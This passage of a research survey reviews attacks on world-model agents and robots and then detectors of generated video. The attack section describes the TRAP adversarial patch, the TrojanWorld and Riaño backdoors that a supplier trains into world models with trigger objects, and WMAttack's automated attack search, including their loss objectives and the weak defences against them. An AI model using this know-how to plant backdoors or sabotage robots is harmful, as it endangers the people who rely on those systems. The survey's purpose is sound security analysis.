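A robot can also check its imagined future against what happens next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, let a robot plan up to 64 actions at once. While the robot moves, a small network compares the imagined frames with the latest camera image, taking into account the remaining actions and the instruction. If the network's confidence falls below 0.5, the robot replans. In one trial, a robot hanging up a mug stopped halfway through its second set of actions, replanned and succeeded, whereas it failed when it always carried out all 64 actions.

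Across 50 simulated tasks with random variations, the method succeeded in 88.2% of trials, compared with 87.4% for the same model without the check. On six tasks with a real robot, the advantage was 13.3 percentage points. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) instead feeds the difference between the predicted and observed states into the next prediction.

Such comparisons are well suited to detecting surprises like a slipping object. They are weaker against an attacker because the later images come from the same camera as the images used to imagine the future. If the same perturbation distorts the imagined frames and the later images in similar ways, the two may still agree. Wang and colleagues trained their network on failed trials and deliberately scrambled actions, neither of which prepares it for manipulated images.

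*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks each set of actions before the robot moves. The system settles on the proposed actions first, then generates an imagined future from them. This could reduce the mismatch that Dai and colleagues exploited, where the imagined future showed a different movement from the one the robot made. A separate network uses the imagined future, the current camera images, the robot's position and the planned commands to estimate the risk. If the risk is too high, the robot backs away and plans again.

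In new scenes of familiar simulated tasks, this check cut the share of trials with a hazard, such as a collision or a dropped object, from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. On a real robot, it reduced hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 staged cases. Shan and colleagues created their training hazards by altering the robot's movements, so these results cover dangerous actions viewed through a camera that no one had tampered with. An attacker who controls the camera could distort both the current view and the future predicted from it. The robot's position and planned commands would remain accurate, but they don't include the location of a cup or a person's hand. The check would need to get that from another source, such as a touch or distance sensor outside the attacker's control.

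## Attacks on how an agent ranks its imagined futures

A planner acts on whichever imagined future scores best, so an attacker only has to change which one ranks first. Chen and colleagues corrupted the futures that a planner was comparing and did no measurable harm, but their attack did not target the ranking.

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup past a vase and scores five plans:

| Plan | Normal score | All five lowered by 3 | Only the top score lowered by 1 |
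| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass on the left | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Pass on the right | 8.6 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Lift the cup over the vase | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Wait | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Push straight through | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Robot's choice** | left | left | right |

Lowering all five scores equally doesn't change the robot's action, but lowering only the top score by 1 does. The harm depends on which plan then ranks first, and here that plan is passing on the right, which is almost as good. To make the robot hit the vase, the attacker would have to raise the last plan's score by more than 7 or lower the other four below it.

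### What the agents rank

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe a widely studied agent that plans in this way. It encodes what it observes as a latent state, samples sequences of actions, and predicts the latents and rewards that each sequence would bring. The score of a sequence of H actions is

J = Σ γ^h · R(z_h, a_h) + γ^H · Q(z_H, a_H), summed from h = 0 to H − 1

Here R is the predicted reward for taking action a_h in state z_h, Q estimates the reward after the last step, and γ gives later rewards slightly less weight. In the standard settings listed in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), the agent looks three steps ahead and scores 512 sequences in each of six rounds, or about 3,000 imagined futures for each action it takes. It carries out the first action and then plans again.

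After each round, TD-MPC2 moves its search towards a weighted average of the sequences rather than just picking the one with the top score. If the weights are proportional to e^J, lowering the top score in the example by 1 cuts that sequence's weight from 55% to 31% and raises the runner-up's from 37% to 56%. Lowering all the scores equally still leaves the weights unchanged.

TD-MPC2 has no decoder, so it doesn't generate frames of the futures it imagines. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which can turn its latents into frames but doesn't use the frames to act. DreamerV3's actor, the network that chooses actions, learns from imagined sequences of latents during training. At run time, the actor chooses an action directly from the current latent, without comparing imagined futures.

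Attacks on these agents therefore corrupt a predicted sequence of states, not a video. The argument about order also applies to a robot that scores generated clips, because it also acts on the highest-scoring option. The size of the effects may differ, though, because these agents are small and act in simple simulated scenes, while a video planner uses a different encoder and can compare far fewer futures. A video planner can also check its frames for visible faults, which is impossible with TD-MPC2.

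### Rankings that fail without an attacker

Even without an attacker, a long search can produce a bad ranking, since a planner that searches longer finds more plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran planners for 30 rounds and tested the best plan after each round. In a simulated task where the agent must find its way through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, although the plans' predicted scores kept improving.

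In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predicted cost hardly separated failed plans from successful ones, with an AUC of 0.51 on the wall task and 0.55 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. The failures on the wall task came mainly from training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the frames, and correcting the data raised success to 82%. A planner thus already exploits its model's errors, and an attacker only has to add errors or enlarge existing ones.

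### TRAP: a patch that lowers the best scores

*TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026) covers part of the agent's image with a visible patch. The attacker computes one patch, using white-box access and a few recorded episodes, and adds it to every image. The paper calls the method a backdoor, but it changes no weights and puts no hidden behaviour into the model, so it is better described as an adversarial patch.

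The standard patch has a size ratio of 0.09, presumably 9% of the image area, and a limit of 64, presumably out of 255 colour levels. The printed formula replaces the pixels under the patch, so the limit applies to the patch's own values, not to how much the image changes.

Let ΔJ_{b,k} be the patch's effect on the score at step k of imagined future b. For each future, the attack selects the steps that score highest without the patch and averages the effect over them:

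S_b = average of ΔJ_{b,k} over the highest-scoring steps of future b

It then minimises a soft minimum of these averages, a smooth approximation of the lowest one. To stabilise the optimisation, it also adds ΔJ² to the loss for any step whose score rises and (ΔJ + β)² for any step whose score falls by more than a margin β. With β = 2, a rise of 1 adds 1, a fall of 1 adds nothing, and a fall of 5 adds 9.

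This loss selects the best steps within each future and doesn't compare futures with each other, although Duan and colleagues call it a ranking loss. Lowering every future's score equally would therefore also reduce the loss. The soft minimum may make the effect uneven. It gives the most weight to futures whose scores have already fallen furthest, whereas Duan and colleagues write that it emphasises those that are hard to lower. If the scores of two futures have fallen by 3 and by 1, a standard soft minimum gives them weights of 88% and 12%.

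The table shows how much of its usual reward each agent lost on some of the tasks:

| Agent | Task | Loss with random patch | Loss with TRAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD-MPC2 | Hopper hop | 51.2% | 99.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | Cheetah run | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| TD-MPC2 | Walker walk | 1.9% | 92.4% |
| DreamerV3 | Cheetah run | −0.4% | 22.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Walker walk | −0.2% | 18.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter (survival game) | −0.1% | 63.2% |
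| DreamerV3 | Breakout (Atari) | 97.1% | 98.8% |

A random patch alone cut DreamerV3's reward by at least 90% on all four Atari games, so the results on those games give little evidence of how much optimising the patch helps. The reported success rates also rely on a lenient criterion, which counts an episode as a success if the reward falls at all. By that rule, the random patch succeeded in 48% of DreamerV3's walker episodes without lowering the average reward.

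On the two tasks both agents performed, TD-MPC2 lost four to five times as much as DreamerV3. This fits the idea that ranking is the weak point, because only TD-MPC2 ranks futures as it acts. But the agents also encode images differently and have different kinds of memory, which could contribute to the gap. DreamerV3's losses must have another cause. Presumably the patch distorts the latent that the actor uses to choose actions.

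Duan and colleagues also compared the rank of each imagined future with and without the patch, and many of the ranks changed. A uniform drop in scores would not change the ranks, but a random patch might, and they show no comparison with one.

With a limit of 32, the full attack reduced the agent's reward by 41.4%. The reduction was 32.2% without the penalty for rising scores, 35.1% without the penalty for excessive falls, and 31.3% without either. Removing the main loss made the attack almost useless, as expected, because no remaining term rewards lowering a score. Comparing the main loss with one that lowers the scores of all steps equally would better test the focus on high-scoring steps. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) cites TRAP as early direct evidence of attacks on ranking. TRAP's results are strong evidence that a patch can disable TD-MPC2, but weaker evidence that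 it does so by reordering the agent's imagined futures.

### TrojanWorld: a supplier's hidden preference

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a supplier could build a backdoor into a trained world model that customers download. The model behaves normally until a trigger object appears in the camera's view. The agent then favours an action the supplier chose.

The supplier first trains a normal agent, freezes the part that chooses actions, and retrains only the world model. The training has three objectives in addition to ordinary prediction:

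- **While the object is visible, favour the target action.** For an actor, the loss is the distance between its action and the target. For a planner, the loss compares plans that differ only in their first action, and the plan that starts with the target action has to beat its strongest rivals by a margin. With a margin of 1, a rival at 8 and the target plan at 6, the loss is 3, and it disappears once the target plan reaches 9.
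- **Without the object, decide as before.** An actor has to choose the same actions as in the original agent. For a planner, the scores of a shared set of plans have to keep their distances from the average. The loss ignores a shift common to all plans, since that can't change the order.
- **After the object has gone, keep favouring the target action.** This applies the first objective to the next few decisions.

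The planner's version attacks the order directly, because lowering all scores equally would not reduce its loss.

Huang and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 and two actor-based agents, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, on simulated tasks from four benchmarks. The trigger was a magenta sphere that touched nothing. It appeared halfway through each episode and stayed for 16% of its length. The table gives the typical deviation from the target action, first while the sphere was visible and then after it was removed. For agents without the backdoor, the deviation was between 0.75 and 1.19.

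| Agent | DeepMind Control | MetaWorld | MyoSuite | RoboDesk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.17 / 0.01 | 0.32 / 0.38 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.31 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.22 / 0.87 | 0.42 / 0.70 | – | 0.09 / 0.98 |

The lowest deviation with the sphere visible was 0.026, for R2-Dreamer on DeepMind Control. Without the sphere, the backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal reward. Each result comes from only ten episodes per task, so a small loss of performance could have gone unnoticed.

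The two actor-based agents, which carry a memory from step to step, kept the preference after the sphere was removed. On one DreamerV3 task, the deviation after removal was 0.008 with the third objective and 0.80 without it. TD-MPC2, the only agent of the three that ranks futures as it acts, soon behaved almost normally again. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short memory, but they also trained it to keep the preference for only two decisions after the sphere was removed, compared with eight for the other agents, which may have contributed. When they kept the sphere visible throughout a TD-MPC2 task, the agent lost 99.8% of its reward, compared with 18% when the sphere appeared only briefly.

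*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a planner by a supplier who controls only its world model. The planner keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost and searches again around them. During training, the attacker runs a differentiable imitation of this search and adjusts the world model until the search arrives at the target action whenever the trigger is present.

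On four simulated tasks, the planner's action then pointed close to the target direction, with cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.95. Without the trigger, the success rate was 1 to 8 percentage points lower than with the original models. With the trigger, it fell to between 1% and 29%. The effect again ended as soon as the trigger disappeared.

Their ablation shows that a trigger that disturbs the latents is enough to make this planner fail, but choosing its action requires control of the ranking. Without the loss based on the imitated search, the cosine similarity on the arm-reaching task fell from 0.95 to 0.14, so the attacker no longer controlled the action. The planner still succeeded in only 4% of triggered trials.

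### WMAttack: searching for the most damaging attack

A weak attack can make a vulnerable agent look safe, as happened with LingBot-VA. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for strong attacks. It tries to find the change to the images that most reduces the agent's reward, and does not target the ranking.

The search chooses among five existing attacks, including the driving attack PhysCond-WMA, and sets the perturbation budget, the number of optimisation steps and how to divide the effort over an episode. For a new task, it starts with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour. A small language model then proposes new settings, short trial runs score them, and the results guide the next proposals. The score is

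U = D + 0.25·F − 0.15·log(1 + T) − 0.05·V

D is the relative loss of reward, F is how often the action changes, T is the running time and V is the variation between runs.

On 26 Atari games with DreamerV3, the average loss D was 1.034, compared with 0.446 for random search and 0.497 for a search guided by a language model without the stored experience. A loss can exceed 1 because some games have negative scores. Private Eye had a loss of 7.146. Without it, the averages are 0.79, 0.41 and 0.42, so the search still caused nearly twice the damage of either alternative. On 20 control tasks, the loss was 0.682, compared with 0.352 for random search. The loss for TD-MPC2 was 0.621 on ten control tasks, but Guo and colleagues give no baseline.

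Part of the advantage on Atari may come from stronger perturbations. Fourteen of the 26 best attacks used a perturbation budget of at least 20 out of 255 levels, and six exceeded the stated upper limit of 20. The ablation also does not make clear where the gain comes from. The full method reached a loss of 0.665 and a version without stored experience or feedback reached 0.615, while feedback alone reached only 0.349.

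### Access and realism

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Knowledge of the model | Trigger in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAP | The agent's images | White-box | Patch inserted digitally |
| WMAttack | The agent's images, changed anew at each step | Mostly white-box | None |
| TrojanWorld | Training of the world model | The exact part that chooses actions | Object rendered in the scene |
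| Riaño and colleagues | Training of the world model | The type of planner or actor | Mostly a patch inserted digitally |

An attacker who can edit every camera image and read the model's weights may have simpler ways to sabotage a robot. Black-box access is a more realistic assumption, but the only black-box attack in WMAttack, at its best settings, reduced DreamerV3's reward by only about 9% on average across the 20 control tasks. TRAP's fixed patch could in principle be printed as a sticker, but Duan and colleagues did not print one, and a real sticker would look different as the lighting and the camera's position changed.

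The supplier's route is the most plausible of these. After releasing the model, the attacker only has to get an object into view of the customer's camera. However, Huang and colleagues tested TrojanWorld only in simulation, with images of 64 × 64 pixels. The object's placement also matters, since moving the sphere by 2 cm raised the deviation on one task from 0.31 to between 0.36 and 0.51. The threat also depends on customers using other people's world models. Riaño and colleagues note that many laboratories can still train their own, but expect this to change as the models grow.

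### Defences

Simple image filters help somewhat against TRAP, but none of those tested stopped the attack. Smoothing most clearly reduced the loss of reward, while median filtering and JPEG compression had a moderate effect.

Huang and colleagues adapted three existing backdoor defences to counter TrojanWorld and tested them on one DreamerV3 task, so the results don't show whether the defences would work for planners. Removing 15% of the model's rarely active features and retraining it on clean data reduced the agent's loss of reward from 50% to 28%, but the agent still followed the target action closely while the sphere was visible. The second defence, which identifies suspicious features and then retrains the agent, left the backdoor intact and lowered normal reward from 654 to 438. The third, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and filter it out, changed almost nothing.

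Riaño and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Moderate retraining on clean data did not remove the failure, and retraining aggressive enough to remove it made normal control substantially worse. A detector could recognise the trigger during use but could not restore the correct action. The robot could still stop safely, which is often better than taking the action the attacker chose.

A planner can also check its plans before ranking them. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions that led from one predicted state to the next. If the inferred actions don't match the planned ones, the planner penalizes the plan. On the wall task, this raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and added at most about 3% to the planning time. But the check can do harm where the ranking was already sound, and on another task success fell from 67% to 52%.

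The check was not tested against deliberate attacks, and it would probably miss some. A patch can give the planner a false starting state from which the predicted movements still match the actions. A backdoor can change the rewards without changing the predicted movements.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes hardening the model itself by training it on the small changes to latents and actions that most increase its prediction error. This makes predicted costs vary more smoothly from plan to plan, which might leave an attacker fewer sharp errors to exploit. The method doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, who controls the training and can add a backdoor afterwards.

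## Temporal signs that a video was generated

Detecting that a model generated a clip requires different evidence from detecting that someone tampered with the generation. In the attack on driving models described earlier, an oncoming bus turned into a truck. A detector of generated video should flag that clip, but it should also flag the clean version, because the same model made both. A robot's imagined futures are always generated, so a check for tampering has to compare them with the model's normal output. The detectors in this section only test whether a video was generated, which is what a newsroom or a video platform usually wants to know.

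Researchers give two explanations of how generated video differs from real footage over time. One is that generated video is too inconsistent, with edges that wobble, textures that flicker and motion that stutters. The other is that it is too regular, changing by small and similar amounts from moment to moment, while real footage changes unevenly.

Many of the results below are average precision (AP). To compute it, a tester ranks all clips from most to least suspicious, goes down the list, and notes at each generated clip what share of the clips so far are generated. AP is the average of these shares. If the order is generated, real, generated, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and AP is 83%. When half the clips are generated, random ranking gives about 50%.

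### Flaws between frames

DeCoF, from 2024, is an early detector based on the inconsistency account. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *MTOR* that visible flaws in single frames tend to be specific to one generator, so a detector that learns them may miss videos from another. DeCoF therefore suppresses these flaws when it extracts features from the frames, and learns from the consistency between frames instead.

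Xue, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Video Forgery Detection with Optical Flow Residuals and Spatial-Temporal Consistency*, look for stuttering motion. If F_t is the optical flow from frame t to the next frame, the residual is

R_t = F_{t+1} − F_t

A pixel that moves 2 places to the right in both steps has a residual of 0. If it moves 2 places and then 5, the residual is 3. Steady camera movement therefore cancels out, while sudden local changes remain. One image network classifies the residuals, another classifies the ordinary frames, and the detector averages their scores.

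Xue and colleagues trained both networks on 600 real clips and 600 clips from the generators Moonvalley and Sora. They tested the detector on ten generators, including these two, with real clips from a different collection. Its accuracy ranged from 94.1% to 100%. The residual network alone had an accuracy of 69% to 99%, so much of the detector's accuracy came from the look of single frames. The 69% was on text-to-video clips from the generator Pika, where the residual network's AUC was 0.97, so it ranked the clips well but the fixed cutoff between real and generated was in the wrong place.

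Residuals worked better than plain optical flow, raising accuracy from 60% to 79% on 48 clips from Sora and an unstated number of real ones. Xue and colleagues interpret the residuals as traces of motion anomalies. However, a network trained on labelled examples will use any difference that separates generated clips from real ones, including unusually small residuals, so its accuracy doesn't show whether generated motion is too erratic or too even.

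### Unsteady vanishing points

*Grab-3D* (Chen, Karaoglu and Gevers, 2025) provides more direct evidence of inconsistency. A vanishing point is where parallel lines seem to meet in a picture, as railway tracks do on the horizon. Its position depends on the direction the camera points, not on the camera's location. If a camera turns smoothly in a still room, the vanishing points should move smoothly too. In the paper's examples, they do so in real footage but jitter, drift or suddenly change direction in generated footage.

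Their method finds straight edges in each frame, groups them by direction and estimates three vanishing points. It describes these with 21 numbers, including their positions in the picture and the matching directions in 3D. A transformer reads the sequence of numbers and the changes between frames. It also receives measures of instability based on a running average of the vanishing directions it predicts:

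Û_t = α·U_t + (1 − α)·Û_{t−1}

Here U_t is the predicted direction in frame t, and α sets how quickly the average follows it. With α at 0.5, a direction that moves through 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees stays within 0.9 degrees of its running average, while one that jumps through 10, 14, 9 and 13 degrees is up to 2 degrees away.

Chen and colleagues built a collection of 5,542 clips in which only the camera moves, because the edges of moving people and objects would disturb the estimate. The real clips come from collections made for 3D reconstruction. The generated clips imitate them and were made from descriptions of the real clips and sometimes their first frames. After training on Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX, Grab-3D had an AUC of 0.996 on new clips from the same generators. On generators it had not seen, its AUC was 0.96 for Stable Video Diffusion, 0.92 for Sora 2, 0.94 for Veo 3 and 0.98 for Gen-4.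 It averaged 0.95 on these four, compared with 0.83 for the best competing detector.

The test gave the detector information that it would not have in practice. The detector needs the camera's focal length and similar values to convert picture positions into 3D directions. Real clips came with their own values, while each generated clip was given those of the real clip it imitated. A suspicious clip from the internet has no matching real clip to supply them. Treating real and generated clips differently may also have helped the classifier tell them apart.

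Frame rate is another possible clue, because the Stable Video Diffusion clips run at 8 frames per second and the real ones at 16 or 30. A vanishing point has more time to move between frames at the lower rate. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Sora 2 clips run at 30 frames per second, like most of the real ones.

### D3: how evenly a clip changes

Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025), in *D3*, also start from differences between successive optical flows, but they find that generated video is too smooth. Their name stands for "detection by difference of differences". The idea is easiest to see with an object that moves along a line:

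| Positions in four frames | Steps | Differences between steps | Standard deviation of the differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, −2 | 1.5 |

Both objects travel from 0 to 6, but one moves at a constant speed while the other speeds up and then slows down. The differences between successive steps are called second differences, and for positions, they correspond to acceleration. According to Zheng and colleagues, real videos resemble the second row because many influences act on a real scene at once, while generated videos resemble the first.

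D3 itself doesn't track positions. It takes up to two seconds of video at 8 frames per second and uses a pretrained network to turn each frame into a list of features, f_k. It then computes the distance between neighbouring frames and the change in that distance:

F₁(k) = ‖f_{k+1} − f_k‖ / Δt

F₂(k) = (F₁(k) − F₁(k − 1)) / Δt

Δt is the time between frames. The final score is the standard deviation of F₂ over the clip, and a low score suggests that the video was generated. D3 needs no training on real or generated examples, but someone still has to choose the cutoff score.

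D3 measures how evenly the picture changes. This is only loosely related to whether objects accelerate as physics requires, because a distance has no direction. For example, an object that moves through positions 0, 2, 0 and 2 keeps reversing direction, but all three distances are 2, so the second differences are 0.

The score also depends on how much the picture changes overall, since doubling all the distances doubles the standard deviation. A real landscape filmed from a tripod could therefore look generated, while camera shake or a cut to another scene makes a clip look real. Part of the difference in scores between real and generated clips may come from how people film and edit, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim that generators fail to reproduce real dynamics.

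Zheng and colleagues tested D3 on 40 sets of generated clips from four collections: GenVideo, EvalCrafter, VideoPhy and VidProM. On GenVideo, which covers ten generators including Sora, Gen2 and LaVie, D3 averaged an AP of 98.46%, compared with 88.07% for the best competing detector. Using the standard deviation of the distances F₁ instead of the second differences still gave 95.69%. On EvalCrafter, the second differences improved AP much more, from 86.40% to 98.87%.

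The choice of feature network made little difference. The average AUC on GenVideo was 0.977 with the standard network and 0.955 with MobileNet, a small image network. Replacing the distance with cosine similarity lowered the average AUC to 0.913. Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of the feature vectors, so the absolute size of the changes seems to carry useful information.

D3 failed on one of the 40 sets, the clips from Text2Video-Zero, where its AP was 45.11%, no better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues explain that this generator's frames fit together so poorly that its clips resemble a chaotic series of images. The clips' second differences are then as large as those of real footage. D3 thus depends on generators being good enough to produce smooth video.

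### ATSS: frames with the same caption

*ATSS* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the excessive regularity of generated video to the way people control generators. A prompt or starting image applies to the whole clip and may keep every frame close to the same content, a constraint that real scenes lack.

One detector samples eight frames and uses the program BLIP-2 to write a caption for each. It then builds three eight-by-eight tables of cosine similarities, which compare the frames with each other, the captions with each other, and every frame with every caption. In a clip of a dog that walks past a fence, stops and digs a hole, the captions should change. If they all describe a dog beside a fence, the caption table has high values throughout. Small transformers process the three tables, and a classifier combines the results.

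Wang and colleagues trained ATSS on about 950,000 real clips and 98,000 clips from Pika. On GenVideo, AP was 97.56%. The contribution of each table is surprising:

| Tables used | AUC on GenVideo |
| --- | --- |
| Frames with frames | 0.493 |
| Captions with captions | 0.899 |
| Frames with captions | 0.921 |
| Both tables that involve captions | 0.920 |
| All three | 0.971 |

The main evidence in ATSS is that the frames' descriptions are too alike, not their appearance. The table that most directly measures whether frames look too alike was useless for ranking clips on its own, though its accuracy at a fixed cutoff was 66%, which is better than guessing. Adding it to the other two tables raised the AUC from 0.920 to 0.971, so it contains information that helps ranking only in combination with them.

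A single unedited shot of one activity gets similar captions throughout, whether it was filmed or generated. The real test clips come from MSR-VTT, a collection of web videos, and any cuts in them would make their captions more varied. ATSS may therefore partly detect whether a clip was edited together from several shots.

ATSS performed worse on videos from Sora (85.75% AP) and StreamingT2V (81.25% AP). Wang and colleagues suggest that Sora's motion is closer to the natural variety of real scenes, and that StreamingT2V's refinement stage removes repetitive patterns. If so, this sign could become weaker as generators improve.

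### MTOR: six measures of regularity

In MTOR, the same team measures regularity directly and calls it temporal over-regularity. The detector again samples eight frames and describes each with 16 lists of features, called tokens, which stand for different parts of the picture. It computes six numbers:

- **Whole frames.** It averages the tokens in each frame and compares neighbouring frames. The mean and the standard deviation of these similarities are two of the six numbers.
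- **Parts of frames.** It matches every token with the most similar token in the neighbouring frame, in both directions, and averages the similarities. Their mean and standard deviation over the clip give two more.
- **Each frame against the rest of the clip.** It matches the frame's tokens with those of all other frames. The last two numbers are the standard deviation of the result and its average change from one frame to the next.

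For example, similarities of 0.97, 0.97 and 0.97 between neighbouring frames have a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0. Similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.93 have a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Wang and colleagues found that generated clips on GenVideo tended towards the first pattern on all three levels. The regularity score is a weighted sum of the three means and three standard deviations.

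Across five collections with 46 sets of generated clips, the regularity score alone had an average AUC of 0.946. A separate classifier, which uses the video's overall look and an automatic caption, reached 0.972, and averaging the two scores gave 0.979. The regularity score separates real from generated clips well, but it adds little to a classifier that already uses the video's appearance and content. On GenVideo and VidProM, adding it slightly lowered AP.

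Sampling may exaggerate the regularity that ATSS and MTOR measure. If a detector spreads eight frames evenly over a clip, they are about 0.6 seconds apart in a four-second clip and 2.3 seconds apart in a sixteen-second one. Neighbouring samples from the longer clip will usually differ more, even if both clips show the same kind of motion. Many generators in these tests produce only a few seconds of video, and web clips are often longer. D3 avoids this problem by using a fixed frame rate and at most two seconds of video, so its results are better evidence that generated video changes more evenly than real video.

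### Paths and probabilities: ReStraV and STALL

ReStraV (2025) treats a video as a path through feature space, with one point per frame. It measures the length of each step and how sharply the path turns. If s_t is the step from frame t to the next, the turning angle is

θ_t = arccos( s_t · s_{t+1} / (‖s_t‖ ‖s_{t+1}‖) )

This angle is 0 degrees when the path continues straight and 180 degrees when it reverses, so the back-and-forth motion that D3 misses would stand out. The method builds on the perceptual straightening hypothesis that the visual system represents natural videos as straighter paths than those their pixels trace. Wang and colleagues describe ReStraV as a statistical analysis of these angles and distances, using features from DINOv2, an image network.

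STALL (2026) combines estimates of the probability of each frame and of each transition to the next. Like D3, it needs no training on generated clips. A transition that is improbable in real footage could be suspicious for various reasons, so STALL does not clearly fit either account.

Wang and colleagues reran these detectors for their comparison with MTOR. The table gives the average AP in per cent for each collection:

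| Detector | GenVideo | EvalCrafter | VideoPhy | VidProM | GenVidBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3, original results | 98.46 | 98.87 | 99.16 | 88.46 | – |
| D3, rerun | 92.16 | 93.64 | 92.37 | 84.73 | 91.05 |
| DeCoF, rerun | 81.67 | 85.10 | 48.45 | 90.11 | 85.59 |
| ReStraV, rerun | 90.34 | 90.64 | 87.42 | 77.80 | 81.33 |
| STALL, rerun | 78.54 | 82.08 | 76.54 | 80.44 | 72.66 |
| ATSS, original results | 97.56 | 98.61 | 96.38 | 95.02 | – |
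| MTOR, regularity score only | 94.28 | 96.28 | 95.13 | 89.28 | 91.14 |
| MTOR, complete | 98.74 | 99.27 | 98.15 | 96.41 | 96.24 |

The reruns come from a team with a competing method, and D3 scored 4 to 7 points lower in its rerun than in its original tests. The reruns may have lowered the scores of ReStraV and STALL too. Wang and colleagues also wrote their own version of DeCoF because no official code was available. Their comparison tables contain at least one error, since two unrelated detectors in the ATSS paper have identical scores for every generator.

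D3 uses a single number, yet its rerun averages 90.8% over the five collections, only 2.4 points below MTOR's regularity score, which combines six numbers with weights learned from examples. ReStraV's average combines very different results for different generators. On GenVideo, its AP was 99.92% for Gen2 and 71.28% for VideoCrafter.

### Latent Advection Deficit: what motion leaves unexplained

A fast camera movement changes almost every pixel, even when nothing is wrong with the video. In *Latent Advection Deficit*, Umar, Sahar and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the change that remains after accounting for motion. Advection is the physics term for a flow carrying something along.

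The method takes 16 frames and encodes each one as a latent, using the image encoder from Stable Video Diffusion. It then applies the idea of warping error to these latents, shifting each one according to the optical flow and comparing the result with the actual next latent. The deficit is

deficit = E_unexplained / (E_total + ε)

E_total is the average squared difference between neighbouring latents before the shift, and E_unexplained is the difference that remains after it. The constant ε (0.0001) prevents division by zero. If the total is 10 and the remainder is 4, the deficit is 0.4. A higher deficit suggests a generated video, so the method belongs to the inconsistency account.

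Real video also has a considerable deficit, because things come into view, light changes and flow estimates are imperfect. The deficit averaged 0.43 across 50 real clips. Swapping two neighbouring frames raised it to 0.71, and dropping every second frame raised it to 0.62. Playing the clips backwards left it at 0.43, so the measure doesn't detect motion in an impossible order, such as a broken cup reassembling itself.

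The main test covered 519 real clips and 448 generated ones from seven generators, including Pika, CogVideoX and the world model Cosmos-3 Nano. The deficit alone had an AUC of 0.79. Umar and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.83 by combining it with three simpler measures of how much the flow and the latents vary, which had an AUC of 0.75 on their own. They kept related clips, such as a real video and a fake generated from its first frame, together in either the training data or the test data.

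These figures are lower than those for D3 or MTOR, but the tests differ too much to rank the methods. On 385 clips, the combined detector caught about 90% of the generated videos but wrongly flagged 26% of the real ones. Umar and colleagues warn against using the score as the only basis for accusing anyone of faking a video.

The deficit depends on visible motion and closely spaced frames. Its AUC was 0.85 for clips with a lot of motion and 0.66 for clips with little. In a test with only 32 pairs of clips, the AUC fell from 0.84 at 30 frames per second to 0.50 at 10. Larger gaps between frames make optical flow harder to estimate, which may leave more of the real motion unexplained.

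On 200 clips from FaceForensics++, half with manipulated faces, the combined detector's AUC was only 0.56. Most of each manipulated frame is still real footage, so the detector has little generated motion to find. A video with a low score may therefore still be manipulated, and a high score doesn't show that someone tampered with a generator.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Generated video can be too regular and too inconsistent at the same time, because the measures use different denominators. D3 and MTOR look at the amount of change and its variation. The advection deficit looks at the share of change that motion can't explain. Here are two clips with invented values:

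| Clip | Total change | Change left after accounting for motion | Deficit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Generated | 4 | 2.4 | 0.60 |

The generated clip changes less overall than the real one, and the amount of change that motion doesn't explain is also smaller. But motion explains a smaller share of the total change, so a detector that measures this share flags the clip as faulty, while one that measures the amount of change registers little.

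The choice of features can reverse the result. When Umar and colleagues computed the deficit from raw pixels instead of latents, the AUC fell to 0.38, and a value below 0.5 means that real clips tended to have the higher deficit. They suggest that pixels pick up sensor noise, changes in lighting and errors in the estimated flow. Real footage is then less orderly than generated footage in pixels, as the over-regularity account predicts, but more orderly in latents.

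An average over a whole frame can change smoothly even when small parts of the picture are inconsistent from one frame to the next. For example, as a generated dog walks past a fence, two slats may merge and separate again while the scene's colours and layout stay the same. Whole-frame features barely change when this happens, but a method that tracks straight edges may detect it.

The best evidence that both signs occur together comes from Chen and colleagues, who also ran D3 on their clips of still scenes. D3 treats even change as a sign of generation, and its AUC was 0.69 for Stable Video Diffusion, 0.77 for Sora 2, 0.83 for Gen-4 and 0.87 for Veo 3. The generated clips therefore tended to change more evenly than the real ones, yet a detector could still identify them from their vanishing points with an AUC of at least 0.92. That detector is a trained network, so its accuracy doesn't prove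 that it relied on jitter in every case.

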